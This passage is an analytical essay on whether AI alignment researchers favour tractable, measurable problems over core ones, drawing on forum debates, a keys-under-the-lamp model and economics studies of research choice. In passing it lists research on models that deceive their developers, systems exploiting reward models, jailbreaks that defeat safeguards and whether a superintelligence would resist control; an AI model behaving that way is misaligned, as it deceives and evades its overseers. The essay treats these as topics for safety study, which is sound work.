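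Someone replied that the flinch certainly happens, and that researchers were more honest about it five years earlier. They would say almost openly that the real problems were too hard, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related to safety. If this is accurate, it is good evidence that incentives affect what people work on, but weaker evidence for a reflex, because these researchers knew what they were giving up and why.

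The doubter accepted that people sometimes choose problems largely because they can make progress on them, but still rejected the flinch. The doubter thought that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the big problem, and that roughly 90% were doing work that looked good by that standard, though the proportion was probably lower among researchers they didn't know. Another participant, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing things that were tractable, legible or comfortable. Both views are impressions of people the participants happened to meet, and they may not conflict, since comfortable work can still help with the big problem.

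The doubter also proposed a rough test. If researchers are flinching from problems whose importance they could see, Wentworth should be able to talk some of them out of their research agendas, and the doubter was fairly sure that he couldn't. Wentworth's model can explain this failure, since it predicts that someone argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another. But then nothing Carol says could count against the model, because it treats good and bad reasons for choosing the easier problem the same way. An observer would have to look at something other than her reasons, such as whether she can still describe the hard version of the problem accurately a year later, and whether she would go back to it if offered two years of funding.

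A more sympathetic commenter thought that most people never get far enough to avoid the hard problems of alignment by reflex. In the commenter's view, it is much more common, even among very able people, not to have thought about what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. A mentor can correct that oversight by asking a newcomer how the project is supposed to help. The question is less likely to help someone who avoids the hard problems by reflex, because they will already have an answer.

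### How advice could add to the shift

Advice most directly affects a newcomer's first choice of project. She hears that she should pick something with a clear test, and picks a measurable problem she would otherwise have passed over. In the table, this is the change from a 50-50 starting split to a 20-80 one. The advice has no effect if she would have chosen the measurable problem anyway, because it looked more enjoyable or she already knew the methods.

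A newcomer's choice of problem also depends on who can supervise her. Mentors can most easily help with projects like their own, where they know which experiments tend to fail and what a good result looks like. If selection for measurable problems has already left few experienced people on a core problem, a newcomer who wants to work on it may not find anyone to teach her. Newcomers who follow the advice to take a project from a mentor then end up on the same topics as existing researchers, even if their mentors never mention metrics.

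A doctoral student in physics raised this difficulty in the discussion of Wentworth's essay. The student had no alignment ideas yet and was happy to be an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions, but knew of no route except MATS and feared ending up in streetlight research. One person replied that the programme would push the student toward such research, both during the project and afterwards. Another thought that even a useless project there would let the student argue with other researchers about their priorities, and that the student could drop the project later. Both replies seem reasonable, and which one is right probably depends on what kind of funding is available when the programme ends.

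Funders and employers affect who stays in the field. One participant in an earlier discussion, who had spoken with funders, said that grantmakers in AI safety mostly go by superficial markers and seldom look deeply at technical details. A junior researcher described being in a "paper grind" and said they would have stopped grinding sooner had it not been for short grants that required visible progress. Even a defender of MATS thought its scholars shouldn't feel pushed into competitive grant applications so early, and hoped to find money for some of them to explore for one or two years without a six-month deadline. In the selection model, short grants matter because they add decision points, so someone who reapplies every six months has twice as many occasions to fail to show results as someone who reapplies once a year.

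Employers may select for a particular kind of person as well as for results. The commenter who thought most people never reach the wall suspected that this was a larger part of what had gone wrong, but had no hiring data to support the guess. In the commenter's view, AI companies do a lot of engineering-heavy alignment work, so they hire very good engineers, who tend to be good at making immediate progress on a problem someone has prepared for them. These engineers tend not to spend much time on which broad direction to take or whether an interesting local problem matters for superintelligent AI. Someone with the opposite strengths might do badly at the interview, however good the advice they received as a student.

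Wentworth describes another form of selection at the companies. A chief executive wants to win the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person), but also needs a safety strategy, so he consults two prominent thinkers. The first thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The second's views can, with some effort, be read as permitting it. The executive adopts the second thinker's approach, and the version that spreads through the company is even more favorable to racing. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* who disliked most of it agreed that companies certainly have incentives to think alignment is easy. But this executive chooses the more convenient theory and would do so even if it were harder to test than the other one, so giving students better advice about choosing problems would not change his decision.

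These pressures would exist even without the advice. A funder who had never heard of it would still find it easier to renew Bob's grant than Alice's. In the table, if the advice stays and funders keep 60% of the people who have no output instead of 30%, the core share rises from 3.8% to 12.8%. If the advice is dropped and funders don't change, the share rises to 13.5%. On these invented numbers, patient funding does about as much as dropping the advice, and doing both raises the share to 37%.

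The slowest effect is on what newcomers learn to count as progress. A student who has always worked on problems with a clear test may come to feel that a month without a result is wasted. After months of work, Alice understood why a problem is hard, which might have saved the next person some time, but she is unlikely to list that as an achievement. One commenter pointed out that people hear about projects that worked but seldom about attempts that failed. Newcomers therefore get a misleading picture of where effort produces results, and may repeat failures that nobody wrote up.

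Introductory courses may have a similar effect. A critic of the main introductory course at the time complained that its organisers had dropped the module on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. The critic also said that three fifths of the articles in the course's short track on why alignment is difficult were about training models on human or AI feedback. A newcomer who had read only those articles wouldn't have encountered the problems that worry Wentworth, so she couldn't have chosen to avoid them.

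Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, had made a harsher version of this complaint in 2022. He wrote that almost everyone in AI safety was there to work on "problems on which they can appear to succeed" and then publish a paper claiming success. He asked why they would take on something harder and less pleasant, at which they would fail, if they could get funding this way. He thought the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

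Yudkowsky's charge goes further than the selection model because it concerns researchers' motives. In the model, Bob needn't care about appearances, and he can sincerely believe in debate and still keep his place because his outputs are visible. Yudkowsky gave no count of papers or researchers. He also believed that he could see the lethal problems and nearly everyone else could not, so people who disagree with him about those problems have little reason to accept his description of their motives. His point about recognizing progress is harder to dismiss, because if experienced researchers can't agree on which results bring the field closer to safe AI, newcomers have few ways to learn what progress looks like except by watching what gets published and praised.

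Wentworth has similarly argued that the typical researcher decides which work a field admires, so a few excellent people can't set its standards alone. He illustrates the problem with a story about a farmer who makes a leprechaun show him the tree where gold is buried. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree and goes to fetch a shovel, and when he returns, every tree in the forest has a ribbon. In the same way, a large amount of weak research could make good work hard to find, even if nobody stopped doing good work. This is one way the field could be harmed in the case shown in the last row of the table, where 150 more people join and the number working on the core problem stays the same.

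Others found this too pessimistic. The AI researcher Leo Gao said that in many fields most work is predictably bad and a few people do good work anyway, a point that the unfriendly reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* later repeated. Gao compared alignment with research on making AI more capable, where for a long time the most admired papers were not the ones that mattered. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and almost nobody noticed a paper that now looks central, on how performance improves with scale. The field still progressed. But the people making larger models could see the models improving, which kept them going without much admiration from colleagues. Researchers working on an ill-posed problem may lack that encouragement.

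### Whom to recruit

Neither of Wentworth's mechanisms affects someone who can make progress on a core problem. She doesn't leave like Alice, because she has results to show, or turn back like Carol, because she sees a way to start. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he therefore proposes recruiting such people. In his experience, they are most often physicists, who tend to see ways to start as soon as they understand the hard parts. He was thinking of the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, though he doesn't think that only theorists can make progress.

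He blames the present situation mainly on where newcomers come from. As he understands it, most have entered through university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good. Their members are fairly ordinary science and engineering students, and he thinks the core problems need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate. He doesn't think the doctorate itself is necessary, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they admire progress on core problems and don't pick up the field's current standards.

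The later reviewer wrote that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS scholars. Figures posted in the original discussion give this some support. Only about 20% of the scholars in roughly the previous four rounds had been undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses and two websites.

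These figures suggest that the student clubs are less important than Wentworth thought, at least for this programme. They aren't conclusive, because a professional who applied after a friend's recommendation may have joined a club years earlier. They are also little help in estimating how many scholars have the technical depth he wants. The figures don't affect the selection model, because Alice could be a 35-year-old engineer and still have nothing to show after six months.

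It is also uncertain whether physicists would do better. One commenter asked whether anybody had tried putting postdoctoral physicists on the core problems to see if they made progress or just stayed stuck for longer. Another thought the work needed a willingness to remain confused more than exceptional technical ability, and pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went for years without publishable results on their main questions. Wentworth replied that he cared mostly about how much applied mathematics physicists know, because people usually start making progress on a problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know.

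Yudkowsky was less hopeful about this kind of recruiting. He warned that brilliant people from fields with quick feedback had chosen places where others could easily see their brilliance, and might not do as well elsewhere. He didn't expect that paying them $5 million each would produce great alignment work, although he gave talented and well-read people in their twenties better odds than a random stranger. A separate community also might not share Wentworth's view of the core problems. One of ILIAD's organisers called blanket dismissals of mainstream alignment research silly, and described research on debate, Bob's topic, as vitally important.

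Wentworth's remedy also weakens the case against the advice. If ordinary newcomers can't make progress on core problems, sending them to measurable ones takes little away from work on the core problems, since they would have left like Alice or turned back like Carol. The harm would fall on the few who could have made progress but took a safe project first. To protect them, a mentor would have to recognise them before they had any results, or give many more people time to find out whether they could make progress.

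## When the easier, measurable problem is the right one to work on

Looking under the streetlight can make sense even when the keys are probably somewhere else. The chance that an hour of searching a place will turn up the keys is the chance that they are there multiplied by the chance of finding them in that hour if they are.

### How long to stay under the lamp

Suppose the drunk thinks there is a 90% chance that he dropped his keys in the park and a 10% chance that he dropped them under the lamp. The park is dark, so if the keys are there, an hour's search has only a 2% chance of finding them. Under the lamp, the chance is 50%. The first hour is then worth:

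- Under the lamp: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5.0%
- In the park: 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%

He should start under the lamp, although he is fairly sure that the keys aren't there.

If he finds nothing in the first hour, he should think it even less likely that the keys are under the lamp. There was a 5% chance that they were there and he would miss them, and a 90% chance that they were in the park, so the chance that they are under the lamp is now 5/95, or about 5.3%. A second hour there gives him a 2.6% chance of finding them, still more than the 1.9% chance in the park. If that hour also fails, a third would give him only a 1.4% chance, compared with 1.9% in the park, so he should move to the park.

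If he has ten hours in all, this plan gives him a 21% chance of finding the keys. Spending all ten hours in the park gives him 16%. Staying under the lamp gives him just under 10%, and more time there would hardly improve his chances.

The table shows how the plan changes with his opinion about where the keys are.

| Chance that the keys are under the lamp | Value of first hour under the lamp | Value of first hour in the park | Failed hours under the lamp before leaving |
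|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% | Never start |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | Never start |
| 10% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 2 |
| 50% | 25.0% | 1.0% | 5 |
| 90% | 45.0% | 0.2% | 8 |

Searching under the lamp is pointless if the keys can't be there. But with these numbers, the first hour under the lamp is worth more than an hour in the park as long as the chance that the keys are there is above about 4%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% should therefore both start under the lamp, and they disagree only about how long to stay.

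That threshold depends on how much easier it is to search under the lamp, which in this example is 25 times easier. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* suggests a rough upper limit of 100 times. At that limit, a chance of about 1% would be enough to justify the first hour. A researcher who thinks an easy problem has a one in a thousand chance of mattering would still have no reason to choose it.

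The drunk's stopping rule is also easy for him to follow because he knows his keys when he sees them, so he can tell when an hour of searching has failed. A researcher working on a measurable problem may publish a paper every few months, like Bob in Wentworth's selection model, and never feel that she is failing. To use the rule, she would have to decide beforehand what she should have learned about the core problem by a certain date, and drop the measurable problem if she hasn't learned it.

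### How likely the keys are to be there

One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much so-called streetlighting correctly prioritises tractable problems. An earlier comment on the essay gave a fuller argument. Theorists often disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and the lists of core problems that Wentworth linked to don't match. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano once wrote 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky's list. Most people's views about the core problems must therefore be wrong, and a researcher who sticks to her own view may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that this had historically done as much harm as streetlighting.

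In the example, this is like not knowing which park to search. If the 90% is spread evenly over nine dark parks, an hour in any one has only a 0.2% chance of success, and the drunk should stay under the lamp for five hours instead of two. This is a good argument for tractable work, but only for people who think such work might matter.

Another commenter thought Wentworth had this backwards, and called theoretical work on agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" because it relied on analogies with evolution and on assumptions such as unlimited computing power. In the commenter's view, alignment research became grounded only when people began experimenting with real models, and the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to do so. A critic replied that machine learning theorists make the same kinds of assumptions, and asked what grounded predictions the commenter could make about superintelligent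 systems. The commenter offered some, such as that a superintelligence would act on a collection of rules of thumb. The critic was unimpressed and wanted to know whether it would resist human control.

Leo Gao was sympathetic to the claim that most "prosaic" alignment work, meaning work on systems like the ones companies already build, is basically streetlighting. But he didn't think this meant the whole field was misguided, and he cited the history of language models as a reason. Many older researchers in language and computer vision had insisted that neural networks were making only superficial progress. They said the networks learned syntax without meaning, or had no model of the world, so making them bigger brought nobody closer to real intelligence.

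Gao thinks this belief was reasonable, since even recent networks often had trouble with reasoning that people find easy. In his view, the mistake was to conclude that there had been no progress on real intelligence because no network had yet reproduced all of it. People often make progress on a hard problem through work that doesn't seem to address the hard part directly.

Wentworth partly agreed, but thought people can often tell when a piece of work isn't even indirect progress. He asked whether the work is general enough to stay relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem, which will change several things in ways nobody can yet predict. A filter tuned to the behavior of one model would probably fail this test, while a way of reading the goals of any neural network might pass.

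Gao thought interpretability could pass Wentworth's test too. He compared the test to asking, when GPT-2 came out, whether a program that could write a news story about unicorns was a first step toward general intelligence or just an amusement. Nobody knew at the time. Wentworth agreed about interpretability, which he doesn't count as prosaic alignment. He said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

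Gao and Wentworth disagreed about almost everything else on Gao's list of promising work. The list included small-scale demonstrations of suspected failures, such as a model that deceives its developers, and research on why networks sometimes generalise well and sometimes badly. It also included reward models (which score another model's answers during training) that stay accurate when training strongly pushes a system to exploit them, and ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wentworth thought all of this was basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, apart from one mathematical approach to generalisation. He did say that frightening demonstrations might have some political value.

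Neither of them doubted that researchers can get results on these topics, but they disagreed about whether the results could matter, which is the first probability in the calculation. The history of language models is a good reason not to set that probability at zero just because the work looks superficial. It doesn't help much in deciding how high the probability should be, since Gao picked a case where superficial-looking work turned out to matter, and there must be many where it didn't. But if these topics are far easier to work on, even a small chance that the results will matter may be enough to justify choosing them.

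One participant complained that people who share Wentworth's worries tend to repeat the general objection without tying it to the details of the research. The participant had seen prosaic researchers listen, and even change direction, when someone discussed the conditions under which their work would fail. Wentworth expected almost nobody to do anything useful in response to his own detailed criticism of one research programme, because he thought its supporters would have to think entirely differently. The participant's approach still seems the better way to settle the first probability, because a researcher who hears only that her whole field suffers from the streetlight effect doesn't learn what would be wrong with her next experiment.

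### What one more searcher adds

The calculation also applies to ten people who each search for one hour. If two look under the lamp and eight look in the park, the group has a 21% chance of finding the keys, compared with 10% if everyone looks under the lamp and 16% if everyone looks in the park. The mixed group does best even if all ten agree about where the keys probably are.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the ILIAD organiser who called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly, defends a varied field for similar reasons. He believes mathematical research on alignment is neglected, tractable and perhaps crucial. But he thinks that in many possible futures, theory comes too late or can't produce what is needed, while prosaic ideas work. Where theory succeeds, he expects this to come from engaging with quite ordinary experiments.

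He also finds something to like in most of the work that Wentworth dismisses. He is excited about sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. He thinks that alarming demonstrations probably influence policy far more than a long conceptual essay, and that even talking with a model about its feelings might be valuable. He quotes Adam Shai, who also disagrees with much of the mainstream approach. Shai advises critics to show what is wrong with it or do better themselves, and thinks that turning an idea into a tangible experiment or model is one of the main ways to find out whether it is any good.

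Someone replying to Gietelink Oldenziel agreed that prosaic work was valuable but argued that an additional researcher could do more good in theoretical work, because far fewer people were doing it and the field's prospects were poor without major progress there. In the example, once two people are searching under the lamp, a third adds only 1.25 percentage points to the group's chances, while the first person in the park adds 1.8. A problem's tractability can therefore justify some people working on it without justifying another person joining them.

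The 21% figure assumes that people search independently. Researchers who learned the same methods from the same mentors will tend to miss the same things, so a second person searching the same place may add less than the calculation suggests.

### Extending the light

In the example so far, an hour under the lamp helps the drunk only if the keys are there. But he could also use the light to build a torch. Suppose this takes an hour and raises his chance of finding the keys in the park, if they are there, from 2% to 10% an hour. One hour of building and nine of searching would then give him a 55% chance of finding the keys, compared with 21% for the best plan without a torch. He should build it even if he is certain that the keys are in the park.

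There are precedents for this in science. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2017 that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before they had thermodynamics. A smaller example comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Philosophers had worked on puzzles such as Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver, in which people can't remember whether they have been in the same situation before. One commenter suggested that these precisely stated puzzles helped lead to a more general theory, updateless decision theory, by providing a list of questions for it to answer.

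It is harder to judge whether methods developed on the easier problem will work on the original one. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* warns against starting with an easy part of a project when the project is worthless without a hard part that may be impossible. The danger is greatest when the easy part gives quick feedback or is fun, because the person working on it constantly feels they are making progress. The exception is an easy part that helps with the hard part, or at least shows how tractable it is.

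A reader of that essay thought the warning seldom applied. It makes sense to attack the hardest part first if the whole problem is solvable, most of the benefit can't be had without solving the hardest part, and there is no easy way to check the approaches to the easier parts. The reader thought these conditions almost never hold together. But people who believe that a slightly misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone will think the second condition clearly holds for alignment, so they have more reason than most to heed the warning.

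Another commenter thought that if the hard part needs insights far beyond anyone's reach, researchers have to start with what they can do and keep checking whether the hard part has become more tractable. Much of their work would contribute nothing to the final solution, but nobody can tell in advance which work that will be.

A critic who discusses research plans with newcomers had often heard them say that their work might be a useful part of some bigger solution. The critic partly accepted this as a way to do science before a field has settled methods, but thought alignment was somewhat exceptional. Designing a part to fit a solution nobody has seen yet is itself a difficult problem, and the critic thought these researchers hadn't done the work to solve it. It is fair to expect that work from anyone who says she is using an easier problem to build a tool for a harder one. She should be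 able to describe what the tool would have to do on the harder problem, and ideally try it on a small piece of that problem early on.

### When solving a legible problem brings deployment closer

The drunk who searches under the lamp wastes his time at worst, but Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that work on highly legible safety problems can do harm. Once such a problem looks solved, company leaders and governments have one less reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems they haven't noticed.

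Suppose leaders will deploy a powerful system as soon as the legible problem looks solved, which will take six years. The illegible problem will take eight, so they will deploy two years too early. If extra researchers help to solve the legible problem in four years, the leaders will deploy four years too early. If those researchers instead help to solve the illegible problem in six years, it will be solved by the time the leaders deploy. If someone gets the leaders to understand the illegible problem, they will wait eight years for it to be solved, even if nobody works faster.

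Dai therefore thinks that making illegible problems legible is more important than working directly on either legible or illegible problems, and nearly as good as solving the illegible ones. An obscure problem is hard to solve, and developers are unlikely to implement a solution to a problem they don't recognise. He also thinks that once researchers have made a problem legible, they should be ready to move on, because further work on it may become harmful if other problems are still illegible.

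Dai's examples of legible problems include getting models to refuse to help with terrorism. AI companies have their own reasons to fix such problems before a release, so an outside researcher who helps may only speed up work that would have happened anyway. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai's follow-up list, wrote that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, except when the people doing it can explain why theirs is different or are trying to make illegible problems clearer to their colleagues.

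*Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists much broader illegible problems. They include the concentration of power that could result if advanced AI systems coordinate very well, the possibility that attack will be easier than defence, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. Dai also thinks AI systems will need to be competent at philosophy before people can rely on them for safety research. He said he felt some hopelessness about making all of these problems legible to the people who matter.

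None of these problems has an obvious metric, but Dai's argument is about whether leaders know of a problem, not whether it can be measured. If they have never heard of a well-defined problem, solving it wouldn't remove any of their reasons for waiting.

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. In the invented example, if leaders are going to deploy in year five regardless, solving the legible problem in year four is useful. Dai replied that he could restrict his argument to problems that are likely to delay deployment. That seems right, but his objection then applies to much less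 safety work. The Pentagon contract is also weak evidence that leaders wouldn't wait, because an offensive chatbot is a much smaller worry than a system that might cause a catastrophe.

Dai got the idea after feeling inexplicably bad on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Another critic responded to this example by discussing work on the model spec, a document describing how the company's models should behave. The critic thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor spec, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec. The critic added that problems often become more tractable as they become legible, because researchers can demonstrate them in real models and test solutions. Dai had assumed that legible and illegible problems were equally tractable. If they usually aren't, the easier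 problem may still be the better choice, though more people will be working on it once it is legible.

Wentworth agreed with much of Dai's thinking but was less worried about lost time. He thought the ways people make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and his main example was training models on human feedback. He was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will react badly to it. Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form. Wentworth thought that case was different because capabilities researchers build the dangerous thing themselves. Dai pointed out that somebody still has to deploy it too early or fail to secure it.

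Christiano's defence of work on human feedback, as Dai restates it, is a version of the torch argument. Aligning far more capable systems is a less legible problem than aligning current ones, but it may require knowledge and skills that researchers can gain only from current systems. Dai questions how strong this dependency is, and asks whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to aim at.

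Other readers thought work on legible problems could slow deployment. If a problem becomes legible gradually, trying to solve it may be a good way to get more people to notice it. One reader's example was defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If researchers keep showing that the defences fail, policymakers have a stronger case for caution.

One reader thought that Dai's logic was already present in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who asks how technical research now could improve AI companies' later alignment plans. The reader suspected that Dai and prosaic researchers disagree mainly about which problems leaders already understand, or will understand before they deploy AI that transforms society. Dai counts most prosaic safety work as legible, but many of the people doing it may think that executives still overlook the problems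 they work on. Asking executives which unsolved problems would make them delay a release could settle part of this disagreement, although they may act differently under competitive pressure.

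## What studies of research choices show

In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, the economists Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a group of searchers learns the value of one option before the search begins. They built a mathematical model, tested its predictions in a laboratory experiment, and looked for the predicted pattern in forty years of genetics research.

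### When a known option hurts a group

Suppose five people choose among five projects in two rounds. In each round they take turns, seeing what the others choose but not what it is worth. At the end of the round, everyone learns the value of each project that somebody chose. People who choose the same project all get its full value, much as many researchers can build on one published finding. One project is worth 6. Each of the other four has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. (The values and chances come from an example in the paper.)

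If nobody knows which project is worth 6, the five people spread out and try everything. They find a project worth 15 about 59% of the time, all take the best project in the second round, and average 15.4 each over the two rounds.

If everyone knows which project is worth 6, each person can be sure of 12 by choosing it twice. Someone who tries an unknown project while the others choose the known one averages 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, for a total of 11.4. So everyone chooses the 6 both times and nobody finds a 15. The information is accurate and each person uses it sensibly, but they all end up worse off because none of them considers what the other four would learn from a risky choice.

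The table shows how this changes with the value and rarity of the best kind of project.

| Best kind of project | Average per person if nobody knows which project is worth 6 | Average if everyone knows | Effect of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 15, 20% chance | 15.4 | 12.0 | Hurts |
| Worth 15, 5% chance | 9.9 | 12.0 | Helps |
| Worth 25, 20% chance | 22.9 | 22.9 | None |

In the second row, a 15 is so rare that the group does better by settling for the 6. In the third row, the best project is valuable enough that people search for it anyway. The information does harm only when searching is worthwhile for the group but not for any one member.

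For the experiment, Hoelzemann and colleagues recruited 180 people, mainly students, through an economics laboratory in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems, again in two rounds. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, the least valuable gem, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. The players knew these chances and what each gem was worth. In some games they also saw what one mountain contained.

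When the players knew where a ruby was, they explored a smaller share of the other mountains, a drop of 39 percentage points. Their chance of finding a diamond, in games that had at least one, fell by 56 percentage points. Knowing the location of a topaz made no clear difference, and knowing the location of a diamond naturally helped a great deal.

The ruby lowered the groups' earnings by only about 5%, because a guaranteed ruby is worth a lot. How serious that loss looks depends on whether one cares about average returns or about finding diamonds. Someone who thinks advanced AI will be unsafe until researchers solve a particular core problem cares mostly about finding diamonds.

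The effect also depended on whether players had to compete for a gem. When only the first three people to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, diamond finds dropped by about 24 points, though this estimate was less certain. When only the first person could earn anything, the ruby made no difference to how much people explored. Science seems closer to the version in which everybody gets paid, because follow-on projects receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that reached a finding first, according to an estimate cited by Hoelzemann and colleagues.

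The experiment isolates one cause of narrow searching. The players had no mentors or grant deadlines, no reputations to protect and nothing to flinch from, yet a known, fairly good option was enough to keep them from exploring. A newcomer who can extend a published method and expect a workshop paper is in a similar position.

But the players also knew that diamonds existed, how common they were and what they were worth, and they recognised one as soon as somebody found it. Alignment researchers disagree about whether equally valuable results exist in their field, how common they are, what they are worth and how to recognise them. If a newcomer can't tell a valuable result from a minor one even after finding it, she has even less reason than the players had to leave a safer problem, though the experiment didn't test that.

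### Why researchers ignore some genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues then studied the search for genes that cause disease, which has more than 19,000 candidates. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. They kept returning to that gene and didn't find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. The first leads on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, were weak. Researchers tried a wider range of genes and had found the cause by 1991, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

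To see whether this was typical, they used a database that scores each link between a gene and a disease by the strength of the evidence. They called a gene a breakthrough if its score was in the top 10% and a medium find if it was in the 30% below that. Then they compared diseases by the best gene that anyone had found before 2000. In a sample of 4,760 diseases, those with a medium find were 10.5 percentage points less likely to get a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and breakthroughs came about 1.7 years later. (Hoelzemann and colleagues put the first figure at 16 points in their summary, but in their results a figure that large appears only for the diseases with the fewest researchers.)

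The delay after a medium find remained when the analysis was limited to diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, so the lack of a better gene to find in some diseases doesn't fully explain it. Among these diseases, the number of new genes that researchers tried over the whole period no longer differed, although it dipped in the years just after the medium find. The scores are an imperfect measure of value because they depend partly on how many publications support a link, so a gene can score well partly because many people studied it.

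The study tried to establish cause and effect by using the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study if mice have a counterpart. Researchers tend to reach such genes earlier, whether or not they matter for a given disease. A disease was therefore more likely to get a medium find early if many of these convenient genes happened to be medium finds for it. With this method, the estimated harm rises to 60 percentage points. That number is hard to interpret because the comparison group here includes diseases that already had a breakthrough before 2000, and part of the gap exists by definition. The study is also a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed.

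In the quarter of diseases with the most lead scientists, a finding of medium value had no clear effect. A larger field may escape the problem because some people will look elsewhere to avoid the crowd. If alignment works the same way, growth would help even if most of the new people worked where it is easiest to look.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues tried to explain why researchers study some human genes much more than others. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes at a time and used it to predict the number of publications on each remaining gene. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

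Fifteen of the features did nearly as well as all 430. They included the gene's length and how much of its product various tissues contain, which affect how easily older laboratory methods could detect it. Adding the number of publications on related genes in other species raised the correlation to 0.87. Habit mattered too, since the 16% of genes reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

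Researchers' choices partly reflected importance, since the most-studied genes were three to five times more likely than others to show genetic signs of mattering for health. But those genes received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones, which Stoeger and colleagues consider disproportionate. This comparison is suggestive at best, because nobody knows how many papers there should be on a gene that is five times more likely to matter.

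The funding data are stronger evidence. The same kind of model predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and actual spending. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and those features alone gave 0.43. If the agency's main interest were disease, the disease features would presumably have predicted its spending better than the original features did.

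No publication had focused on 27% of genes, though for 83% of these neglected genes there was already some data from which a researcher could plan an experiment. Stoeger and colleagues warn that working on such genes may be a career risk for junior scientists. They also found that grants for exploratory research, which don't require preliminary data, funded work on much the same genes as other grants did. This suggests that announcing money for exploration may not be enough to get neglected genes studied. They recommend stable, long-term support for people who study the unknown.

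A later study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, traced where little-studied genes drop out of research. These genes often turn up in the results of experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, but researchers tend to leave them out when they summarise and write up the experiment, and the studies that follow don't bring them back. Better tests alone wouldn't have solved this problem, because researchers had already measured the genes. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* described similar neglect early in the pandemic, when researchers were under great pressure to find anything useful, though it was too soon to know how important the ignored genes were.

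All of this evidence comes from genetics, where researchers broadly agree on what they are looking for. They can check afterwards whether a gene causes a disease, which lets economists count breakthroughs. Nobody can make a comparable check in alignment, so the streetlight effect might be worse there, but it would also be much harder to measure.

### Data-rich topics and AI tools

A third study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether convenient tools narrow what scientists study. The researchers analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six fields, including biology, medicine and physics. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, and checked a sample of its choices against experts' judgements. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

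Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how widely the points in batches of papers were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. AI papers were most common on topics with plenty of data. A topic's earlier popularity, citations and funding made almost no difference to how common they were. In their preprint, Hao and colleagues described this as scientific activity "under the lamp post".

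The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers are less than 1% of the sample, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% less ground. The figure is based on the distance from the centre of a batch to its farthest paper, so a single odd paper can change it, but a second measure that doesn't depend on one outlier also showed AI papers covering less ground. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which may bring them closer together in this space even when their topics differ. Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

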